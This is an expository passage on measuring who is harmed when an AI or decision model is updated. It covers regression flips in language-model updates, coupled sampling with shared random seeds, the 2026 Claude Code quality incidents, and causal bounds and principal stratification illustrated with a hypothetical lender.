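The new version was more accurate in 29 of the 30 combinations of test and update, but every combination had negative flips. In the most extreme case, Mistral on MATH, accuracy rose by 1.8 points, but the new version failed 248 of the 449 questions that the old version had answered correctly. Some of these losses matter less than others. Accuracy on GPQA is close to the 25 percent that guessing would achieve, and when a lucky guess is followed by an unlucky one, the user hasn't lost a model that could reliably answer the question.

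Some signals come from a single version of the model, such as its confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own answer. Others compare versions. For example, *likelihood drift* measures how much more probability one version gives a text than the other does, and *representation drift* measures how far the model's internal activity has moved. Sheng and Lu started with the new model's confidence and checked whether adding another signal improved the ranking. The score in the table's last column is the chance that a randomly chosen flip ranks above a randomly chosen answer that stayed right.

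No signal worked best everywhere. On the multiple-choice exams and the easier mathematics, confidence was usually enough. On MATH, likelihood drift raised the score by 0.055 to 0.079 for three of the five updates and made almost no difference for the other two. On MBPP, it helped in four of the five updates, by up to 0.103. HumanEval showed both the largest gain, 0.215 for Gemma, and a loss of 0.112 for Mistral, but these figures are unreliable because each update had only 10 to 17 flips. Combining several signals rarely did better than using the best one. The old model's low confidence predicted flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro but was often close to useless on the programming tests, so the flips were not simply questions that were hard for the old model.

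These scores cover only questions that the old model had answered correctly, and an operator in daily use doesn't know which questions those are. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63, not far above chance. The score for directly comparing the two versions' answer probabilities also fell, from near-perfect to 0.67–0.77. A different answer must be wrong if the old one was right, but when nobody knows whether the old one was right, the difference could equally be an improvement. Without an answer key, replay also shows only that an answer changed, not whether it got worse.

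Sheng and Lu also simulated sending the riskiest 10 percent of questions back to the old model, in three combinations of test and update. For Gemma on HumanEval, this repaired 5 of the 17 negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two combinations, it repaired between a quarter and a third of the flips but produced no net gain, because the old model missed other questions that the new one would have answered correctly. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so an operator choosing in advance should expect to do worse. The method also needs access to a model's internal probabilities, which customers of a closed model usually don't have.

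### When one model gives different answers

Most chatbots and coding assistants can give different answers to the same input. A language model writes in small pieces of text called *tokens*. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A user who asks the same question twice can get a correct answer and then a wrong one from the same model.

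Suppose an old and a new assistant each answer a question correctly 80 percent of the time. If an operator asks each one once, the chance that the old one is right and the new one is wrong is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 percent. A flip count would include such a result as a regression even if the new assistant were an exact copy of the old.

The 16 percent figure depends on drawing the two answers independently. The operator could keep each assistant right 80 percent of the time but link the draws so that both are right or wrong together, or so that one tends to be right when the other is wrong.

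| How the operator pairs the draws | Both right | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky together | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Independently | 64% | 16% | 16% | 4% |
| Lucky at opposite times | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |

The proportion of "right, then wrong" pairs can be anything from 0 to 20 percent. It can't be higher, because the new assistant is wrong only 20 percent of the time.

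One way to choose a pairing is to give both models the same *random seed*, the starting number from which a computer generates its random numbers. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, do this with a procedure called *Gumbel-max*. For each possible token i, the computer takes the logarithm of its probability p_i, adds a random number g_i from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel, and picks the token with the largest total:

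chosen token = the i for which log p_i + g_i is largest.

This picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. To couple two models, the operator uses the same g_i for both. Two identical models then produce identical texts, and the spurious 16 percent disappears.

The procedure also gives sensible results when the new model is better. Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers, and the chance of the correct one rises from 80 to 85 percent. With independent draws, 12 percent of pairs go from right to wrong and 17 percent from wrong to right. With shared random numbers, none go from right to wrong and 5 percent go from wrong to right. The net improvement is five points in both cases, but 12 percent of users would appear to be harmed by the update with independent draws, and none would with shared random numbers.

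Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that coupling is useful for measuring averages, since it needed up to 75 percent fewer samples to detect the same difference in accuracy between similar models. They also found that it can change which model ranks first. When another language model judged answers to 500 open-ended questions, a Llama model and a compressed copy of it tied for first place with independent draws, but only the original came first with shared draws.

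Sharing random numbers between the old and new models is a convention for assigning the reply the old model would have given a particular user, not a way of discovering it. An example in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows this. The example concerns medical decisions, but its numbers work equally well for an assistant with four possible replies.

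| Reply | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in one version | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Probability in the other version | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Suppose the software assigns each reply a segment of the line from 0 to 1, as long as the reply's probability, then draws a random number and returns the reply whose segment contains it. A user of the first version got reply B. If the segments are in the order A, B, C, D, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5, and the same number would have produced C in the other version. If the order is A, B, D, C, it would have produced D. Both orders reproduce every probability in the table, so recorded replies, however many there are, cannot show which reply this user would have got from the other version.

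Oberst and Sontag prefer Gumbel-max because it rules out some odd results, such as a change from B to C when C has become less likely and B has not. That preference is reasonable, but they acknowledge that the assumption can't be tested with data. Corvelo Benz and colleagues likewise say that the assumption must be justified by knowledge of the subject and may not always be appropriate.

If an operator logs the seed for every conversation, what the old program would produce from that seed is definite, and the replay is repeatable. But if the old version had stayed in service, it might well have drawn a different seed for that user. A different but equally faithful sampling program would also have turned the same seed into different words. For similar models, pairing outputs by shared seed generally produces fewer flips than pairing independent draws, and an operator reporting on its own update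 has a reason to prefer the lower count. A rule that relied on flip counts for sampled outputs would therefore have to specify the pairing in advance.

The probabilities themselves don't depend on the pairing, and an operator can estimate them by asking each version the same question many times. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, did this with 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, asking each version ten times. To decide whether a question had really changed, he borrowed a measure from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to judge whether one patient has improved:

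reliable change index = (new share correct − old share correct) ÷ standard error of the difference.

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, 306 questions got reliably better and 254 reliably worse, while overall accuracy rose by 2.8 points. For the Llama 3 to 3.1 update, he compared this method with a single run that takes the model's most probable answer, the kind of test that Sheng and Lu used. A quarter of the changes that the single run flagged were not reliable, and it missed 42 percent of the reliable ones.

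"Reliable" is too strong a word here, though. Cacioli used a single standard error for all questions, so a gap of two correct answers in ten was enough to count as a change. If both versions get a question right half the time, luck produces a gap at least that large in about half of all comparisons. When he shuffled the version labels at random, he got counts as high as 299, so luck alone could explain the 254 questions that got worse. More runs would solve this problem, and they require only computing time. With enough runs, an operator could establish that the chance of a correct answer to one user's question fell from 80 to 60 percent. But the operator still couldn't tell whether that user, who asked once and got a wrong answer, would have got a right one before.

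Free text needs a different comparison because there may be no single correct answer to count. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which both versions respond to groups of related prompts. One language model proposes a description of how the responses differ, and another tests that description on new responses that are not labeled by version. The researchers tried the method on 36 personalities they had deliberately given to a model, and it detected the right one in every run. An operator could use it to learn, for example, that an update made an assistant more hesitant about medical questions, but this would describe the versions' general behavior and wouldn't identify a patient who received worse advice.

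If the invented lender used a language model to read applications and sampled its answers, replay would no longer produce a fixed list of 400 names. An applicant with an 80 percent chance of approval under both versions would appear on some lists and not on others. The lender can avoid this by always taking the most probable answer, or by approving every applicant whose approval probability is above a cutoff. This variation between lists is a good argument against sampling for decisions as important as credit.

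### Claude Code in March and April 2026

A chat or coding session combines most of these difficulties. In early March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, began to complain that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes. These were to settings, stored context and instructions, all of which can alter what a user gets without anyone retraining the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) notes that the underlying model weights were not affected.

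| Change | In effect | Sessions exposed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Those using Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 at the default setting |
| A bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Those using Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 that had been idle for over an hour |
| A new instruction limited the length of the assistant's messages | 16 to 20 April | Those using Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 |

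One person might have met all three problems at different times, and another none. Someone who chose high effort by hand and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until the middle of April. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. It began investigating in early March, but at first it found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. The idle-session bug was especially hard to find, partly because of an unrelated internal experiment and partly because a separate change to how the program displayed the model's reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions. The length instruction had passed several weeks of testing before engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time, using a wider set of tests, and found a 3 percent drop on one of them.

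The year before, in August and September 2025, users had also reported worse answers from Claude. The problem first looked like ordinary variation, but it came from three infrastructure bugs, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Individual complaints are weak evidence when outputs vary anyway, but in both episodes the users were right that something had gone wrong. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints in the later episode were "grounded in real problems".

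If Anthropic's logs include the date, model, effort setting and idle time of each session, the company could list the sessions exposed to each change. Finding out who was harmed is much harder. Suppose a developer's session sat idle over lunch on 30 March, and afterwards the assistant broke a working program. To learn whether the bug caused this, an engineer would have to rerun the rest of the session without the bug. But the assistant would generate different words, and the developer would have responded with different requests, which the engineer has no record of. Similarly, a 3 percent drop on a test doesn't show which sessions went wrong because of the length instruction.

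Some exposed users probably benefited. Anthropic had lowered the default effort because the high setting sometimes made the assistant think for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In its tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, and it used less of a subscriber's allowance. A developer with simple tasks may have been better off in March because of the change.

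On 23 April Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits, without asking anyone to show exposure or harm. The remedy suited some users' loss, since Anthropic believes the idle-session bug also made some users run through their limits unusually fast. But the reset also went to subscribers whom none of the changes had affected, and it didn't help any developer who had already canceled in frustration.

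## Why the number of people harmed can only be bounded

Replay gives the hypothetical lender a list of its 400 adverse flips, but it doesn't show how many of those applicants the refusal hurt. To learn about outcomes, the lender needs an experiment. In a *randomized holdout*, an operator keeps a random share of people on the old model and compares their outcomes with those of people on the new one.

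Suppose that before the full switch, the lender used replay to find the adverse flips and chose at random which model's answer to act on for each one. A year later, 70 percent of those who got the loan had avoided hardship, meaning an eviction or a default, compared with 60 percent of those who were refused. With 200 people on each side, the ten-point gap would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. But assume the holdout was large enough to make both percentages exact, and that they also apply to the 400.

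The lender can then expect 280 of the 400 to avoid hardship if they all get loans, and 240 if none do. The change harms at least 40 people, the difference between these two numbers, and could harm as many as 160.

### From two percentages to a range

Applicants fall into four types, depending on whether they would avoid hardship with the loan and whether they would without it. The change harms those who would avoid hardship only with the loan. Let h be their share of all applicants, which Kallus calls the *fraction negatively affected*.

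Given the holdout results, the other three shares depend only on h. The 70 percent who do well with the loan are either harmed by refusal or do well either way, so the share who do well either way is 0.70 − h. The 60 percent who do well without the loan either do well either way or are helped by refusal, so the share helped is h − 0.10. The four shares add up to 1, so the remaining 0.40 − h would suffer hardship in both cases.

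| When the applicant avoids hardship | Share of the 400 | Population 1 (h = 0.10) | Population 2 (h = 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With or without the loan | 0.70 − h | 240 | 120 |
| Only with the loan (harmed) | h | 40 | 160 |
| Only without the loan (helped) | h − 0.10 | 0 | 120 |
| In neither case | 0.40 − h | 120 | 0 |

No share can be negative, so h is at least 0.10 and at most 0.40. In general, if a share p does well under the old model and a share q under the new one,

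max(0, p − q) ≤ h ≤ min(p, 1 − q).

These limits are the *Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds*. The table's last two columns show that both limits are possible. In each population, 280 people avoid hardship with the loan and 240 without it, so a holdout would give the same percentages in each. A larger holdout would measure the 70% and 60% more precisely, but it wouldn't show how many people would avoid hardship either way.

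The lower limit is above zero only when the average outcome gets worse. If a change harms 150 people and helps 150 others, as in the earlier example, the lower limit is zero.

The range of 40 to 160 covers only the adverse flips. The 500 applicants whom only the new model approves would need their own holdout, and any of them who were harmed would add to the total.

### What recorded features add

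Suppose the application form asks about savings, and exactly half of the 400 have some. The lender goes back to the holdout and calculates the percentages for each half.

| Group | Avoid hardship with the loan | Avoid hardship without it | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with savings | 90% | 95% | 0 to 10 |
| 200 without savings | 50% | 25% | 50 to 100 |
| All 400 | 70% | 60% | 50 to 110 |

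The lower limit rises from 40 to 50 because the overall average combined a loss in one group with a gain in the other. Refusal leads to 50 fewer good outcomes among people without savings and 10 more among people with savings, for a net loss of 40. The upper limit falls from 160 to 110 because only 10 of the people with savings would suffer hardship if refused, so refusal can harm at most 10 of them.

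Kallus's Theorem 2 generalizes this calculation. Write p(x) and q(x) for the shares who do well under the old and new models among people with recorded features x. Then

average of max(0, p(x) − q(x)) ≤ fraction negatively affected ≤ average of min(p(x), 1 − q(x)),

where anyone whose decision stays the same counts as zero. Kallus proves that these bounds are *sharp*, which means that every value between them fits the data. No cleverer analysis of the same data could narrow the range without a further assumption.

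Theorem 1 gives the conditions under which the range shrinks to a single number. For practically every combination of features, one of three things must be true: both models make the same decision, everyone with those features would have the same outcome with the loan, or everyone with those features would have the same outcome without it. If every applicant in some group would suffer hardship when refused, for example, then the people harmed are exactly those who would do well with the loan, and the holdout measures their share. The proof also gives the width of the range for any group whose decision changes:

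width = the smallest of p, 1 − p, q and 1 − q.

This is 5 percent (10 people) for the applicants with savings and 25 percent (50 people) for those without. Together, these 60 people make up the gap between 50 and 110.

The most useful features are therefore those that predict outcomes well. In a simulation, Kallus made the features steadily more predictive, and the range shrank from 0–50 percent to a single value of 25 percent. A lender won't be able to narrow the range to a single value, because defaults depend partly on luck. Better features also require more personal information, and they divide the holdout into smaller groups. In a group of twelve people, outcomes may fall by chance, and a lender that adds up only the falls will count some of this noise as harm. Kallus avoids this problem by using one part of the data to decide which groups do worse and another part to measure by how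 much. If the lender picks the wrong groups, the range is wider than necessary but still valid, provided the lender knows each person's chance of being assigned to each model, as it does in a holdout.

Kallus tried the method on a French trial that had randomly assigned unemployed people to standard help, intensive counseling from the public employment service or intensive counseling from private firms. The outcome was whether they found work within six months. On average, public counseling did slightly better than private, and both did better than standard help. Kallus examined the changes from standard help to each kind of counseling and from private to public counseling. Without features, the lower limit on harm was zero for all three changes. When Kallus added features recorded before the trial, such as age and education, all three lower limits rose above zero, and so did their confidence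 limits. Some people must therefore have missed out on a job within six months because of a change that helped on average.

The trial doesn't show which applicants were harmed. Kallus suggests starting with the groups for which the average effect is negative, which for the lender means the 200 applicants without savings. But between 100 and 150 of those 200 were not harmed.

The lender could instead use the split to refuse only the applicants with savings and keep lending to those without. The number harmed would then fall from 50–110 to 0–10. This rule might still refuse up to 10 people with savings who needed the loan, and lend to up to 50 people without savings who would have been better off refused. The data are also consistent with the rule making no mistakes at all. Kallus shows that this is always true of a rule that gives each group whatever works better for it on average.

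### Assumptions that narrow the range

A lender that wants a smaller range without better features must assume something about how each person's two outcomes are related. The strongest common assumption is *monotonicity*, that the change moves everyone in the same direction or not at all, but it is false here. If it held, refusal would help no one, so the share helped, h − 0.10, would be zero and the change would harm exactly 40 people. In fact, refusal raises the share of good outcomes from 90 to 95 percent among applicants with savings, so it must help at least 10 of them, and the number harmed is at least 50.

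The lender could make a weaker assumption, that refusal never harms anyone with savings and never helps anyone without. That gives exactly 50 harmed, and the holdout can't refute it. But it also means that refusal never spared an applicant without savings from a debt she couldn't repay, which is hard to believe because payday borrowers near the cut-off so often went on to miss other payments.

A milder approach is to limit the correlation between the two outcomes. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, show that, within a group, the fraction harmed depends on p, q and the correlation r between a person's two outcomes:

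h = p(1 − q) − r √[p(1 − p) q(1 − q)].

The holdout gives p and q but not r, because we observe only one outcome for each person. People who know the field may still have a reasonable idea of the sign of r. An applicant with a steady job is more likely than others to do well with the loan, and also without it, which makes r positive. If r is at least zero in both groups, at most p(1 − q) of each group is harmed. That is at most 9 people with savings and 75 without, so the range for the total narrows from 50–110 to 50–84.

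An upper limit on r raises the lower limit on harm. If the lender also assumes that r is at most 0.3, the change harms at least 67 people, including some with savings, even though refusal helps people with savings on average. Wu and colleagues emphasize this result because, without a limit on r, the lower limit on harm is zero for any group whose average outcome improves.

They applied the method to the records of 5,735 critically ill patients, 2,184 of whom doctors had examined by threading a catheter into the artery that leads to the lungs. They estimated that the procedure lowered 30-day survival by 5.5 percentage points on average. The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds put the share of patients harmed between 7.4 and 29.0 percent, and assuming a non-negative correlation reduced the upper limit to 20.7 percent. Patients were not randomly assigned to the procedure, so even the wider range holds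 only if the 72 recorded features capture every reason doctors chose it for sicker patients.

A non-negative correlation is plausible for loans but not certain. Suppose some of the applicants without savings need to repair a van to keep working, and others have a gambling problem. The first group might do well only with the loan, and the second only without it. If there were enough of both, r would be negative, and the number harmed could exceed 84.

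Other researchers try to get an exact number by comparing groups. Wu and Mao (2025), in *The Promises of Multiple Experiments*, combine several trials of the same treatment. They assume that among people who would have the same outcome untreated, the treatment leads to each possible outcome in the same proportions in every trial, even if some trials enrolled sicker people. Shahn and Madigan (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study*, point out that groups within one study can replace separate trials.

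For the lender, the assumption would be that savings make no difference to what a loan does for someone, once we know how she would fare without it. Let c be the share of people headed for hardship whom the loan would rescue, and d the share who would be fine without the loan and would also be fine with it. Each group gives one equation:

0.90 = 0.05c + 0.95d (with savings)

0.50 = 0.75c + 0.25d (without savings)

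The solution is c = 0.357 and d = 0.929. Without loans, 10 people with savings and 150 without savings would suffer hardship. A loan would have prevented hardship for 35.7 percent of these 160 people, so the change harms about 57 of them.

That figure is only as reliable as the assumption. The lender could equally start from how people would fare with the loan and assume that refusal affects them in the same proportions in both groups. The equations then imply that −62.5 percent of the people who would struggle with the loan would do well without it, which is impossible. Wu and Mao prefer to start from the untreated outcome (here, no loan) because it is more natural to ask how a treatment changes someone's existing prospects. With only two groups, the lender can't test the version that gives 57. With three or more, the same c and d have to fit every group, and a poor fit would count against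 the assumption.

Shahn and Madigan argue that the assumption can hold exactly only in unusual circumstances. Someone who would end up in hardship despite having savings probably has another problem, such as an illness, and a loan may be less likely to rescue her. They tried the method on a large experiment to see whether mailings encouraging people to vote in a 2006 primary had put anyone off voting. Whether they grouped people by sex, age or past voting, the method estimated that more than 100 percent of those who would have voted anyway still voted after getting the mailing. After they adjusted for how likely each person was to vote, the estimate was exactly 100 percent, which would mean that the mailings deterred nobody. However, their usual way of calculating a margin of error doesn't work at that limit.

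| What the lender assumes about the 400 | People harmed | Can the holdout test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it ignores savings | 40–160 | Nothing to test |
| Nothing, but it splits them by savings | 50–110 | Nothing to test |
| Refusal never helps anyone | 40 | Yes, and it is false |
| Refusal never harms people with savings and never helps those without | 50 | Not refuted, and not confirmed |
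| Correlation of at least 0 in each group | 50–84 | No |
| Correlation between 0 and 0.3 in each group | 67–84 | No |
| The loan affects people with the same prospects alike, with or without savings | About 57 | Only with a third group |

### Outcomes with more than two grades

Hardship is a yes-or-no outcome, but the lender might prefer to measure each applicant's bank balance after a year and count her as harmed if it is lower than it would have been under the old model. The corresponding limits are the *Makarov bounds*. For any amount t, define

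D(t) = share with less than t under the new model − share with t or less under the old.

The share harmed is at least the largest value of D(t) and at most 1 plus the smallest. Suppose 40 percent of people have less than $500 under the new model and 30 percent have $500 or less under the old. Then at least 10 percent dropped from above $500 to below it. The upper limit holds because anyone who is worse off has less than t under the new model or had more than t under the old one. The lender checks every t and keeps the tightest limits. As before, it can calculate the limits within groups and average them, which never widens the range.

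These bounds can be very wide. If no two of the 400 applicants had the same balance under the old model, the new model could give each applicant the balance of the person just below her, and give the poorest the richest person's balance. The list of balances would be unchanged, so a holdout would show no effect, yet 399 of the 400 people would be worse off. Most of them may have lost only a few dollars, so it makes sense to ask how many lost more than some meaningful amount. Kallus's version of the bounds covers that question too. The correlation method is harder to extend to graded outcomes, because the correlation alone no longer determines how many people are harmed.

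### Harm along separate paths, and simulated people

A refusal can hurt an applicant directly, because she can't repair her van, or indirectly, because she goes to a payday lender. In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) define the fraction of people negatively affected through each path. For direct harm, they compare her outcome if she gets the loan with her outcome if she is refused but borrows the same amount elsewhere as she would have with the loan. Indirect harm is the further harm from the extra borrowing that the refusal causes.

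The fraction of people harmed through the direct path and the fraction harmed through the indirect path don't add up to the fraction harmed overall. In one of the paper's examples, the direct path harms half the population and the indirect path harms the other half, but each person's harm is offset by a benefit through the other path. Nobody ends up worse off, yet the two fractions add up to 100 percent. Both fractions can only be bounded, and even the bounds need stronger assumptions than before, because a holdout includes people with the loan and people without it, but nobody who was refused and then borrowed as if she had been approved.

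A simulator can run each imaginary person under both models and count those who do worse, but the count depends on how the programmers linked the random draws for the two runs, as it did when an operator paired a language model's answers by seed. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (Qi and Xiong, 2026) gives an example with simulated patients in clinical trials. A treatment leads to one of three health states with equal probability, and the risk of a bad outcome is one half in every state. Two simulators both reproduce these probabilities exactly. In the first, each patient would have the same outcome in all three states, so switching treatments harms nobody. The second puts each patient in a different state under each treatment and lets the outcome depend on the state, so switching harms a third of patients. Comparing the simulators' predictions with real data couldn't show which is right,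 because the predictions are identical.

Qi and Xiong also show what knowing about the intermediate states is worth. From the two overall risks alone, the share harmed could be anything up to one half. The states reduce that limit to one third if the treatment affects the outcome only through the state, and if whatever decides a patient's state is independent of whatever decides how she responds to it. They then relax both conditions. Let a be the allowed dependence between the two stages, and b the allowed share of patients who would respond differently in the same state because of the earlier treatment. In this example,

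upper limit = the smaller of 1/2 and 1/3 + (a + b)/2.

Once a and b add up to one third, the limit returns to one half, so the detailed model of the patient no longer tightens it.

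## Grouping people by how they would respond to each model

The lender could measure how refusal affected its 400 adverse flips because replay had already identified them. Researchers who study people usually can't identify such groups. In a drug trial, offering patients a drug affects whether they take it, and taking it affects their health. But if a patient took the drug after an offer, researchers can't observe whether she would have taken it without one.

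In 2002 Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a general method for such problems, called *principal stratification*. Researchers classify people by the pair of values that an intermediate variable would take, one under each treatment. They then measure the treatment's effect within each class, or *principal stratum*. For the lender, the intermediate variable is the decision. Write S(0) for the old model's decision about an applicant and S(1) for the new model's. The strata are then the four cells of the lender's original table: 5,600 applicants approved by both models, 400 by the old one only, 500 by the new one only, and 3,500 by neither. The effect of the change within one of these groups is

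average of Y(1) − Y(0) among applicants with the same S(0) and S(1),

where Y is 1 for someone who avoids hardship and 0 for someone who doesn't.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, explains why the simpler method of grouping people by the decision they actually got is misleading. The people approved under one model are not the same people as those approved under the other. Suppose 5 percent of the 5,600 borrowers approved under both models default, compared with 20 percent of the 400 approved only under the old model and 10 percent of the 500 approved only under the new one. When the lender switches models, the default rate among its borrowers falls from 6.0 to 5.4 percent. The 5,600 default as often as before, and the rate falls only because the lender has replaced 400 risky borrowers with 500 safer ones. An applicant's stratum doesn't depend on which model the lender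 uses, so the lender can treat it like her age or any other fact about her on the day she applied.

### Groups the lender can see

Principal strata are normally hidden, so the effects within them are not identifiable without additional assumptions (Jiang and Ding, 2020, *Identification of Causal Effects Within Principal Strata Using Auxiliary Variables*). A model change is an exception if software alone makes the decision, because the lender can replay every application through both models to find each applicant's stratum. A holdout then identifies the average effect in each stratum.

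Dawid and Didelez (2012), who criticize the method, argue in *Imagine a Can Opener* that a principal stratum is meaningful only if something measurable before the treatment determines who belongs to it. They think such cases are rare because people's reactions are seldom that predictable. Fixed credit models meet this condition because the stored application determines the stratum.

The lender also needs much less data if it knows the strata. Suppose refusal lowers the share who avoid hardship by 10 points among the 400, as in the earlier holdout, and approval raises it by 5 points among the 500. Then 40 fewer people avoid hardship in the first group and 25 more in the second, a net loss of 15 among 10,000 applicants, or 0.15 percentage points. If about two thirds of applicants avoid hardship, a holdout with 5,000 people on each model would have a margin of error of nearly two points. Reducing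 the margin to 0.15 would take about three quarters of a million people on each model. If the lender first uses replay to leave out the 9,100 people whose decision stays the same, it can look for differences of 5 and 10 points among the rest. It would still have to combine several batches of applicants, because 250 people on each model give a margin of about eight points.

People can be classified the same way by their outcomes, Y(0) and Y(1), which define the four types used to bound harm. Even with replay, the lender can't tell which type each person belongs to, so it has only a range for the number of people harmed.

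### Raising a cutoff and replacing a model

Without replay, researchers need assumptions to learn about the strata. One is monotonicity, this time applied to decisions. Under this assumption, the change may take approvals away or grant new ones, but not both.

Raising a cutoff satisfies this assumption. If the lender keeps its model and raises the passing score from 620 to 640, applicants who score from 620 to 639 lose their approval and nobody gains one. Replacing the model usually violates the assumption because the new model ranks applicants differently. If the lender also adjusts the cutoff to keep the number of approvals constant, every lost approval is matched by a gained one.

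The totals can't reveal the violation of monotonicity here, because approvals rose from 6,000 to 6,100, just as they would if 100 people gained approval and nobody lost it. The textbook notes that such data can't refute monotonicity, although monotonicity is a much stronger claim than that the total rose. An analyst who assumed it would wrongly conclude that nobody lost approval under the new model.

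The mistake can also reverse the apparent effect of a loan. Suppose an economist wants to know whether approval helps applicants. She has the results of a holdout covering all 10,000 applicants, large enough to make the averages exact, but no replay. She can use the random assignment to models as an *instrumental variable*, which is something that shifts approvals at random and affects outcomes only by doing so. The standard estimate is a ratio:

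effect of approval = change in the outcome ÷ change in the approval rate.

The ratio works if nobody loses approval. People whose decision stays the same don't affect the change in the outcome, so all of it comes from people who gain approval. Dividing the change by their share of the population gives the average effect on them.

In the lender's case, some people lose approval and some gain it:

| Stratum | Applicants | Effect of a loan on the share who avoid hardship | Change in good outcomes after the switch |
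|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by both models | 5,600 | Not needed | 0 |
| Approved by the old model only | 400 | +10 points | −40 |
| Approved by the new model only | 500 | +5 points | +25 |
| Approved by neither | 3,500 | Not needed | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | | −15 |

The outcome falls by 0.15 points and the approval rate rises by 1 point, so the ratio is −0.15 ÷ 0.01, or −15 points. The economist would report that a loan makes an applicant 15 points less likely to avoid hardship, even though loans help people in both groups. The calculation subtracts the effect on people who lose approval, and dividing by the small net change in approvals magnifies the result. If loans helped both groups by the same 10 points, the ratio would correctly give 10, so the error arises because some people gain approval while others lose it and loans help the two groups by different amounts. With replay, the lender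 can avoid the ratio and compare outcomes within each group.

The ratio also requires that the model affect applicants only through the decision, an assumption statisticians call the *exclusion restriction*. It fails if the new model also sets interest rates, because the 5,600 people whom both models approve might then pay more or less than before. Replay allows a partial check. If the 5,600 fare differently on average in the two arms of the holdout, by more than chance would explain, the model must be affecting them in some other way. Equal averages are some evidence that it isn't, but gains for some borrowers could cancel losses for others.

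### When a loan officer decides

The strata become hidden again if the models only make recommendations. Suppose the old model recommends approving the 400 and the new model recommends refusing them, but loan officers make the final decisions. The lender shows the officers the old recommendation for a random half of these applicants and the new one for the other half. The officers approve 180 of the 200 in the first half and 40 of the 200 in the second. Replay still gives both recommendations for every applicant, but the lender sees what an officer decides about each applicant under only one of them.

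If a favorable recommendation never makes an officer less willing to approve (an assumption called monotonicity), the lender can work out how large the hidden groups are. Of the 400 applicants, officers would approve 80 (20 percent) whatever they saw, refuse 40 (10 percent) whatever they saw, and approve the other 280 (70 percent) only with the old recommendation. Studies of drug trials call these groups *always-takers*, *never-takers* and *compliers*. Monotonicity rules out *defiers*, for whom officers would do the opposite of what the recommendation suggests.

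If the exclusion restriction also holds, the lender can find the average effect on the 280. Suppose applicants whose officer saw the old recommendation are 7 percentage points more likely to avoid hardship. The recommendation made no difference to the other 30 percent, so the effect on the 280 is 7 ÷ 0.70, or 10 points. The lender still can't list the 280. Officers refused 160 applicants after seeing the new recommendation. With the old one, they would have approved 140 of these applicants and refused the other 20, and the files may contain nothing that distinguishes the two groups.

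The exclusion restriction is doubtful here, because an officer who sees a high score may also offer a larger loan. Some of the 7 points would then come from the 80 people whom officers approve either way. Researchers who don't trust the restriction often turn to *principal ignorability*, which assumes that, among people with the same recorded features, the hidden groups would have the same average outcome under a given treatment. After a refusal, applicants whom officers would approve only with the old recommendation would then fare as well on average as applicants with identical files whom officers would always refuse.

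The lender could then estimate how the 280 fare when refused by looking at everyone whom officers refused after seeing the new recommendation, giving more weight to files typical of the 280. The weights come from *principal scores*, the chances that a person with a given file belongs to each hidden group. *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores* (2016) develops this method. Suppose officers approve 95 percent of applicants with savings after seeing the old recommendation and 15 percent after seeing the new one. Then 80 percent would get approval only with the old recommendation and 5 percent would never get it, so each refused applicant with savings has a weight of 0.80 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.94. A similar calculation among applicants whom officers approved after seeing the old recommendation estimates how the 280 fare when approved.

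Principal ignorability fails when officers know something relevant that isn't in the file. For example, an officer may turn down an applicant with a good score after hearing in an interview that her employer is closing. The applicant would probably fare worse than others with the same file, and the lender can't detect this from its data.

Jiang and Ding describe another common strategy, which uses an extra variable that helps predict a person's stratum but is unrelated to the outcome once the stratum and recorded features are known. The loan officer's identity could help predict the stratum, since some officers are more lenient, but it may well fail the second condition. A lenient officer's always-approved group includes applicants whom a strict officer would refuse, and if those applicants do worse, the officer's identity predicts outcomes even within a stratum.

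A medical trial analyzed in the textbook shows how much can remain unknown without such assumptions. Doctors randomly assigned 861 patients with acute lung failure to mechanical ventilation with either smaller breaths or breaths of the traditional size. About 75 percent survived with smaller breaths and 65 percent with traditional ones. Among survivors, 17 percent of the smaller-breath group could breathe unaided by day 28, compared with 21 percent of the other group. Smaller breaths might have slowed recovery, or they might have kept alive some very sick patients who lowered the percentage.

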